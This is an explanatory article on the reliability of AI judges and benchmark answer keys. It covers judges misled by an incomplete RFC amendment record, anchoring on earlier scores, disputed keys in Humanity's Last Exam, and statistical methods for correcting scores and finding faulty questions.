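The judges did almost as well with a line from the complete record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, caught 47. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 had caught 46, Gemini 43, Claude 37 and Gemma 31. The record also reduced false alarms on the 48 decoys. They fell from 8 to 0 for GPT-5.5, from 6 to 0 for both Gemini and Gemma, and from 9 to 4 for Claude.

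A complete record is therefore very useful to a judge, but a test that supplies one shows little about whether the judge can spot a replaced document on its own, because a judge could get a perfect score just by repeating the record.

### With half the entries missing

Shah and colleagues then removed 24 of the 48 entries at random. A lookup in this record still catches only the 24 faults whose entries remain. The next table covers the faults whose entries were missing, for which the record listed the replaced document as "in force". The last column combines this random draw with a second one and gives the loss in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

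| Judge | First draw, texts alone | First draw, with record | Second draw, texts alone | Second draw, with record | Loss over both draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 81 (67 to 92) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 61 (44 to 75) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 31 (17 to 44) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 61 (44 to 78) |

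The judges had the same texts in both conditions, so the extra line alone caused the losses. Adding the record never led a judge to catch a fault it had otherwise missed. Even Claude's eight losses are unlikely to be due to chance. If the line made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008.

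On the first draw, the judges missed 77 of these faults when they had the record. In 75 of those cases they passed the answer without any finding, which left a reviewer nothing to follow up. One of the missing entries concerned RFC 1142, whose successor is titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini caught this fault from the texts but passed it when the record line read "in force".

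The second draw is only partly new evidence, because 12 of its 24 missing entries were also missing in the first, leaving 36 different links across the two. Using both draws is still useful because the choice of links can greatly change a judge's result. In the pilot, which removed a different set of entries, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts. With so few items, the differences between the judges are less certain than the loss they all share.

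### Wording, labels and warnings

The judges saw the same incomplete record in several versions. One replaced "in force" with "no replacement recorded", another labelled the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and a third kept "in force" but added a warning that the record omits some replacements. In a later, exploratory run, the judges had an extra reason code for a record that conflicts with the evidence.

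Each cell below shows how many of the 24 faults with missing entries a judge caught, followed in brackets by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged.

| What the judge saw besides the texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 (6) | 23 (8) | 17 (9) | 13 (6) |
| "In force" | 1 (0) | 9 (0) | 9 (4) | 0 (0) |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 11 (5) | 0 (0) |
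| "In force", as an unverified note | 18 (4) | 24 (10) | 17 (9) | 2 (1) |
| "In force", with a warning | 22 (6) | 23 (8) | 17 (7) | 5 (1) |
| "In force", with a conflict code | 0 (0) | 7 (2) | 13 (5) | 0 (0) |

The wording "no replacement recorded" barely helped, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. That wording is true, so a judge can miss an error because of an omission in the record, even when nothing it reads there is false.

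The unverified label and the warning both worked well for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude recovered to its text-only level, but it had lost only eight catches, and its improvement was not significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 faults it had caught from the texts alone.

Gemini often detected the disagreement, using the conflict code on 14 of the 24 faults and on only one correct answer, a decoy. These reports didn't count as catches because Gemini did not identify the replacement, but a person who reviewed them would have found 14 faults and one false alarm. The other judges had the same code, so a lack of suitable reply options does not explain why they reported so few conflicts. Gemma reported three on these faults, GPT-5.5 two and Claude none.

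### Whether the judges weighed the record or ignored it

The label and the warning brought back false alarms as well as catches. With the warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 flagged as many decoys as they had from the texts alone. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing the record against them. They argue that the record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed both should not have flagged more decoys after a warning about omissions.

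That argument is too strong, because "in force" is weaker evidence when it comes from an incomplete record. Let q be the probability, judging from the texts alone, that a later document has replaced the cited one, and let m be the share of replacements that the record omits. If the record is otherwise correct, the probability of a replacement after reading "in force" is

qm / (qm + 1 − q).

With q = 0.9 and a record that omits 1% of replacements, this probability is about 8%, so a careful judge would pass the answer. If the record omits half of them, the probability is about 82%, and the same judge would flag the answer. It would also flag a decoy if one of its two documents seemed to replace the other. The return of the false alarms therefore doesn't show whether a judge weighed the record or ignored it.

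The published counts also show that the judges still used the record. All four judges caught all 24 faults whose entries remained, both with the unverified label and with the warning. From the texts alone, they had caught between 18 and 23. The judges evidently kept using the replacements listed in the record but stopped relying on the status "in force", which is roughly what the warning calls for.

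Every judge had slightly higher balanced accuracy on the 48 faults and 48 decoys with the warning than with the texts alone. Scores rose from 0.89 to 0.92 for Gemini, from 0.90 to 0.91 for GPT-5.5, from 0.79 to 0.85 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.79 for Gemma. With the incomplete record and no warning, the scores were 0.76 for Gemini, 0.84 for GPT-5.5, 0.80 for Claude and 0.74 for Gemma. Each of these differences comes from a few items, and the comparison would change if fewer entries were missing.

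A developer could also keep the record out of the judge's prompt. A lookup would flag the replacements listed in the record, and the judge would check everything else from the texts. The published counts imply that this arrangement would have caught 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. That is at least as many as with the warning, and eight more for Gemma. The judges would still raise as many false alarms on decoys as they did with the texts alone.

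It is unclear why the judges followed the record so readily. They may have trusted it, reasonably, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it was incomplete. They may also have followed it because the line is short, explicit and close to the instructions, while the replacement has to be inferred from two abstracts. Trust fits the results better for three of the judges, since the warning changed their verdicts without lengthening or moving the line. Neither explanation is well supported for Gemma.

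### How far the results reach

The 48 links are a small and unusually tidy sample. The judges read abstracts instead of full documents, every case had one document entirely replacing another, and the missing entries were random. In a real register, the gaps are more likely to fall on recent amendments or on particular issuers. The commercial judges ran once per prompt, through a service that doesn't report its settings. An AI assistant built on models from Claude's developer wrote the test software and drafted the analysis plan and the paper, though the researchers reviewed its work and all the judges received the same prompts.

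The researchers matched the decoys to the faults on dates and on how similar the two titles were, but not on how similar the abstracts were, which may have helped the judges. When the titles were nearly the same, a replacing RFC usually repeated much of the older abstract (a median similarity of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), while an updating RFC did not (0.17). A judge could therefore separate most replacements from updates by comparing the abstracts.

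Some results suggest that the judges relied on resemblance. Every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as its update. When a replacement had nearly the same title as the document it replaced, Claude caught 30 of 33 faults from the texts and Gemma caught 29. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 and Gemma only 2. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, so judges might catch far fewer outdated citations of contracts, with or without a record.

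Some of the false alarms on decoys may not be mistakes. All four judges flagged RFC 6810, whose update, RFC 8210, describes a newer version of the same protocol. The index counts RFC 6810 as in force, but someone who asks which document specifies the protocol might well want the newer one. The inconsistent use of "updates" that Kuehlewind and Krishnan describe makes such cases hard to avoid.

Shah and colleagues first tried the test on rules for rooftop solar power in India, where no publisher keeps an exact record. An AI system extracted 186 amendments from 111 documents. Two of the researchers checked 34 of these amendments, and 5 recorded no change. Human reviewers also disagreed with the AI-built answer key on 18 of 60 cases, so the researchers did not base their main findings on this material. Real amendment records can evidently contain false entries as well as gaps, and the experiment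 on RFCs covers only gaps.

### Judges anchored by earlier scores

An earlier verdict can also act as a reference, even if the developer didn't intend it to. Many systems have a judge score a draft, send it back for revision, and then judge the new version with the old score still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of these leftover scores.

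Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, but the prompt presented it as genuine. Across 185,271 valid ratings, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition than when the prompt omitted these details. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude accepted texts 22 percentage points less often and GPT-4.1 14 points less often.

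The size of the earlier score seemed to matter less than its presence. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with a probability of about 93% without the extra details. With them, it almost always gave a score starting with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have treated any low score as a sign that the text had already failed once. The prompt also added the attempt number, and nobody tested an irrelevant number in the same place, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

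The researchers tested two changes to the prompt on a single summary, and neither reduced the drop in GPT-4.1's score. The score fell by 0.43 points with the standard prompt, 0.46 with an instruction to disregard the earlier details, and 0.63 when the model had to assess each criterion step by step.

The same instruction worked better on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each sample with one of three categories. For 219 samples, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as if it were an earlier verdict.

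| Prompt | Accuracy without an earlier label | Accuracy with a wrong earlier label | Correct verdicts that changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step by step | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Instruction to disregard it | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Seeing an earlier label also made existing mistakes harder to correct. On 222 other samples that an older classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without seeing the old label and 11.3% of the time when it saw it. With the instruction, the figures were 29.7% and 22.5%, so the old label still had some influence.

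The warning in the RFC experiment was more effective than an instruction to disregard an earlier score, perhaps because it named a specific defect in the record and the judge could consult the texts that contradicted the record. An instruction to disregard a score gives the judge nothing to check the score against. Instructions were also an unreliable way to make GPT-4o follow a swapped reference answer. A simpler remedy for earlier scores is to leave them out of the prompt, which loses no useful information when they are irrelevant. Removing an amendment record, however, also removes the help it gives with the replacements it lists.

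## Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of wrong answer keys on scores

A judge that grades expert-level questions usually needs an answer key, and its scores are then only as reliable as that key. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Experts wrote its key, unlike MT-Bench's references, which GPT-4 wrote. Reviewers have still disputed a large share of the experts' answers.

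The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, and cover over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short, exact answer. The best model tested for the paper scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record, 48.4%, as of 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Developers have since released stronger models, so the best score is probably higher now.

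### How wrong keys got into the exam

The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the question, the response and the key's answer, which the prompt describes as precise and unambiguous. It copies the final answer from the response, explains whether that answer differs meaningfully from the key's, and returns yes or no. It can accept equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Under the prompt, it must not attempt the problem or argue for any answer other than the key's.

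The same kind of comparison helped wrong keys get into the exam. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the question went forward only if all the models failed (or all but one, for multiple-choice questions). A GPT-4o judge compared each model's answer with the contributor's own key to decide whether the model had failed. If the key was wrong, a correct answer counted as a failure.

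This filter can turn a small error rate into a large one. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Suppose that 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and that all of these passed the filter. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 27%. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose the final questions, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

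### Three groups of auditors

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published the best-known audit of the exam's answer key, covering the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the auditors checked the key with independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed research contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29%.

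The exam's maintainers replied in a later version of their paper. They had experts review 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar problems throughout the exam, and then had experts review another 300. Each question's author could answer objections. After the second round, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave a disagreement rate of about 18%.

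In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts assessed the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several models tried to solve each question eight times. The researchers' own experts then made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and an internal expert chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain" because settling them would require unstated assumptions, outside references or expertise that the reviewers lacked.

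| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | About 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, all subjects | 300 | Experts still disagree after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, biology, chemistry and health | A subset | The same | About 18% |
| The same subset, one reviewer's objection being enough | A subset | Any expert disagrees | 25% |
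| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | A repairable flaw in the question, answer or worked solution | 46%, with another 28% uncertain |

The number of reviewers explains much of the difference between the two estimates for chemistry and biology. When Phan and colleagues let a single objection count, their estimate rose from 18% to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's 29%. They argue that one reviewer is often not enough. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the answer key that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions also rest on a contributor's own experiments, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a literature search could make a good answer to either kind look wrong.

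The 46% in *HLE-Verified* covers more than wrong answer keys. It also includes questions where only the worked solution was faulty, which doesn't affect grading, and questions with unclear notation. The researchers did not accept 1,832 questions at the first stage, but they judged about half of the answers to those questions valid. The rest were wrong or could not be verified.

The auditors also had to decide what some questions were about. One concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model in which a smaller "draft" model proposes each word fragment and the main model accepts it with probability

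min(1, P(main) / P(draft)),

where P is the probability that each model gives the fragment. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The original key said less than 1, because the graphics processor computes the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the formula gives. The correction is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who has run the test could defend the old answer. Other corrections are easier to accept. The original key placed the damage behind a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve in the reticular formation, and the corrected key places it in the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

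All three groups had some stake in the result. The maintainers were defending their own exam, FutureHouse used an agent it develops, and Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they scored. On a cautious reading, between a seventh and a third of the answer keys in chemistry and biology are wrong or seriously disputable, and perhaps somewhat fewer across the whole exam. Other researchers found faulty references for 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam, which is within the same range.

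### Scores on the corrected exam

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The "revised questions" in the table are those where they changed the question or the answer. Each score is an average over five attempts.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
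| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points, and the ranking stayed the same except for one broken tie. Some gaps narrowed, with Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 falling from 7.1 points to 4.9 and DeepSeek's distance from Claude Opus 4.5 falling from 5.1 to 2.4. Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 have identical original scores on both sets of questions, which may be a copying mistake. The gains quoted in the paper's text also differ slightly from those in its table.

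The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a flaw that could affect grading. If only the revised questions changed, their share of the set equals a model's gain on the whole set divided by its gain on the revised questions. For GPT-5.2, that share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the calculation gives the same figure for four other models. This is well above the maintainers' 15.4%, though the 26% includes repairs to unclear wording and notation.

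Most of the models did better on the revised questions than on the unrevised ones. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the revised questions and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the others. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and about 40%. One explanation is that the exam's entry filter admitted only hard questions when the key was right, but could admit fairly easy ones when the key was wrong. Another is that the unrevised questions include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

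The corrections may also have favoured the models. Some proposed repairs came from models that had seen earlier model responses to the question. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made every final decision and used model outputs only as auxiliary evidence, but an expert who sees several models agree may find their answer more convincing. The published scores aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

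Errors of this size are much larger than the statistical uncertainty that leaderboards usually report. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, the company ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For a score near 50% on 2,500 questions, the interval is about 2 points either side. It accounts for chance in which questions are in the exam, but not for mistakes in the answer key, which lowered these models' scores by 8 points or more.

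Some evaluators have moved to other versions of the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of the exam's chemistry and biology questions, and Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update as people report problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which lists the tests behind a widely used ranking of models, now classes the original exam as a legacy evaluation and includes HLE-Diamond instead.

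### From wrong keys to a wrong score

A simple formula gives the effect of wrong keys on a score. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the probability that a system truly answers a question correctly, and m the probability that it gives the key's wrong answer when the key is wrong. A judge that always follows the key then reports

reported score = (1 − e)a + em.

With e = 0.10, a = 0.90 and m = 0.02, the reported score is 0.81 + 0.002, or 81.2%. The system loses nine points because some of its right answers differ from the key, and gains 0.2 points from wrong answers that match it.

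Wrong keys lower the best systems' scores the most, because those systems have more right answers that can be marked wrong. If a share e of the keys is wrong, a system that is always right can score no more than 1 − e. If the maintainers' 15.4% were the true share, this ceiling would be 84.6%. A score well above the ceiling would mean either that the auditors had overestimated the errors or that the system had given wrong answers that match the key.

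A system can repeat the key's mistakes if the benchmark's answers were in its training data. Suppose a second system gets 88% of the correctly keyed questions right. On the wrongly keyed questions, it repeats the key's mistake 60% of the time and answers correctly the other 40%. Its reported score is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 85.2%, although it is right on only 83.2% of the questions. It would rank four points above the first system, which is right on 90%. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions partly to detect this kind of overfitting, since a system that has learned the public key should do worse on questions it has never seen.

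A judge that sometimes overrides the key recovers part of the loss. If it overrides half of the wrong keys when the first system's answer is right, the reported score rises by 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 4.5 points, to 85.7%. But the judge will probably also override some right keys. If it rejects 5.6% of the right answers to correctly keyed questions, the score falls by 0.056 × 0.81, also 4.5 points, which cancels the gain. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4o would have recovered much of the loss here, because GPT-5 almost never overrode a swapped reference answer and GPT-4o still rejected most of the true answers.

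The formula assumes that a system does equally well on questions with right and wrong keys, but the corrected scores suggest that this is not true for this exam. If questions with wrong keys are easier, the true score is higher than the formula's estimate.

### Correcting a score from an audited sample

A developer can't correct every key but can often afford to have people check a sample of answers. Let T be the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts and F the share of truly incorrect answers that it accepts. The fire-safety example used these two rates to calculate the share that a judge reports. Working backwards gives

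true share = (observed share − F) / (T − F).

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge in the fire-safety study accepted 85% of the correct answers and 3.2% of the faulty ones. If it accepted 50% of a new set of answers, the estimated share of correct answers would be (0.50 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032), or about 57%.

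The corrected score is sensitive to errors in T and F. If the 85% came from a sample of 100 correct answers, the true T could plausibly be between 0.78 and 0.92, which would put the corrected score between 53% and 63%. The formula can also give impossible results. With these rates, an observed score of 90% would become 106%, which would mean that the rates did not apply to the new answers or that the sample was too small.

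The people who label the sample have to work out the right answers themselves. In the example with 10% wrong keys, auditors who graded by the key would conclude that the judge accepts all correct answers and no incorrect ones. T would be 1 and F would be 0, so the correction would leave the score at 81.2%. Auditors who worked out the right answers would find that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones. The 2% is because 10% of all answers are mistakes, and 0.2% of all answers are mistakes that match the key. The formula then gives (0.812 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), which is exactly 90%.

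These rates are for the first system and would be badly wrong for the second, which had learned parts of the key. The judge accepts about 95% of the second system's correct answers and 36% of its incorrect ones. Correcting its score of 85.2% with the first system's rates would give (0.852 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 94.5%, which is further from the true figure of 83.2% than the uncorrected score. A developer who wants to compare two systems therefore needs an audited sample from each.

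### Estimating with few human labels

Auditing every system makes labels scarce, which is the problem that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* addresses. The method, constrained maximum likelihood estimation (CMLE), combines a small set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. It estimates three numbers together:

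- θ, the share of the system's answers that are failures
- TPR, the share of failures that the judge flags
- FPR, the share of sound answers that the judge flags

Because the method counts failures and not correct answers, TPR is 1 − F and FPR is 1 − T in the notation above.

Each answer in the small set is either a failure or sound, and the judge either flags it or passes it. The probability is θ × TPR for a flagged failure, θ(1 − TPR) for a passed failure, (1 − θ)FPR for a flagged sound answer, and (1 − θ)(1 − FPR) for a passed sound answer. In the large set, where the truth is unknown, the judge flags an answer with probability FPR + (TPR − FPR)θ. The method finds the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the labels in both sets most probable.

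With few human labels, that search can produce implausible error rates for the judge, so CMLE restricts TPR and FPR to ranges calculated from the small set. Each range is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true rate if all values were equally likely beforehand. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 known failures, CMLE keeps TPR between roughly 0.67 and 0.87. If it flagged 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 0.76 to 0.83.

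A 75% interval will often miss the true rate, which biases the estimate of θ. The researchers accept this because narrower intervals make the estimate vary less from one sample to the next. The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's average on the large set and adjusts it by the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. It needs no model of the judge's errors and is unbiased in large samples, but its estimates can vary more when there are few human labels.

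The basic method assumes that the judge is equally reliable on all kinds of answers. A second version relaxes this assumption. It divides the answers into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, estimates the rates in each group, and combines the results.

The researchers tested both versions on synthetic and real data and measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true failure rate. The basic method reduced this error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the answers, and the grouped version reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Because the error is squared, a 30% reduction brings a typical estimate about 16% closer to the truth. The largest gains came when human labels were scarcest.

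These improvements are useful but modest, and they depend on strong assumptions. The two sets must be independent samples of the same system's answers, and the human labels must be right. If people labelled the small set by consulting a faulty key, CMLE would give a more precise estimate of how often the system agrees with the key.

### Voting among judges that make the same mistakes

Another common remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This works well when their errors are independent. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is then wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they are always wrong on the same items, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Judges that follow the same wrong key make the same errors, so adding more of them does not correct those errors.

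Judges share mistakes even without a common answer key. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave five judges 5,003 pairs of an answer and a grading criterion from seven benchmarks with human ratings. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The other three were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The two kinds work so differently that one might expect them to fail on different items.

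When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. In a majority vote among Jev and two of the language models, both language models would have to disagree with Jev to correct one of its confident mistakes. If 96% of their verdicts repeat the mistake, that can happen in at most 4% of cases, compared with about a quarter if the errors were independent.

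Each developer's more expensive model made the same errors. The researchers also tried sending only the decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even when they chose the cut-off in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. The five-judge vote that Yue and Vance tried in training had failed for the same reason.

A vote can still correct random misreadings, since different judges are less likely to misread the same answer. But agreement among judges is weak evidence that their verdict is right. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters on all seven sets of graded ratings. They point out that errors in the human ratings could also produce this pattern, as could a difference in how judges and raters use the scale. Some of the judges' most confident apparent errors may therefore be due to incorrect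 human labels.

### Using models to find suspect keys

The same pattern can help a benchmark's maintainers, because a question on which many models disagree with the key is worth checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this to 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The researchers flagged every question that at most one model had answered correctly and compared it with the original exam materials. They confirmed two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One key gave the answer that a study supported neither kind of inference, when the study supported inference to the population. The other flagged questions had correct keys, but some were difficult and others depended on an image or another question that the models had not seen.

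A count of failures ignores which models failed. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, takes this into account by giving each model an ability and each question a difficulty. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a normal question, stronger models succeed more often. A wrong key can reverse this, because stronger models are more likely to give the true answer and lose the mark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that first estimates the models' abilities, holds them fixed, and then refits each question to see whether it looks mislabelled. It needs only a table of which models got which questions right, so maintainers can repeat it cheaply as stronger models appear. People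 still review the flagged questions. Many of the errors they confirmed came from labels that a benchmark had copied from an older source without checking.

A model's confidence can also help identify faulty questions and wrong answer keys. Zhai and colleagues found that models were 2 to 11 points more confident after a faulty question was repaired, so low confidence may point to missing or contradictory information. If the question is clear but the key is wrong, the model should instead be confident and appear to be wrong. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and correctness, fell from 63 to 28, so faults in the original exam accounted for part of the model's apparent overconfidence.

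All these methods risk removing questions that are hard but correct. Suppose that 100 of an exam's 1,000 keys are wrong and that a method flags 95 of them. On an easy exam, it might also flag 3% of the 900 questions with correct keys, or 27, and most of the flagged questions would have wrong keys. On a very hard exam, the models might fail 40% of the questions with correct keys, adding 360 flags, and only about a fifth of the flagged questions would have wrong keys. A maintainer who deleted every flagged question would lose hundreds of the exam's hardest questions, and every model's score would rise even though the models had not improved.

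When models fail a question, it helps to look at the answers they gave. If the answers vary widely, the question is probably hard or unclear. If they are all the same, the key is more likely to be wrong, though models often share mistakes. In their audit, Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof, and they had experts recheck questions that every strong model had failed. They also kept the 689 uncertain questions in the release, with a note on what kind of expert could settle each one, so a developer can report scores with and without them.

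Checking only the answers that disagree with the key also biases the corrected scores upward, because it restores marks for right answers but never removes marks for wrong answers that match a mistake in the key. In *HLE-Verified*, experts reviewed every question, which should catch some of these shared mistakes. A maintainer who can't have every question reviewed could have experts solve a random sample without seeing the key or the models' answers.
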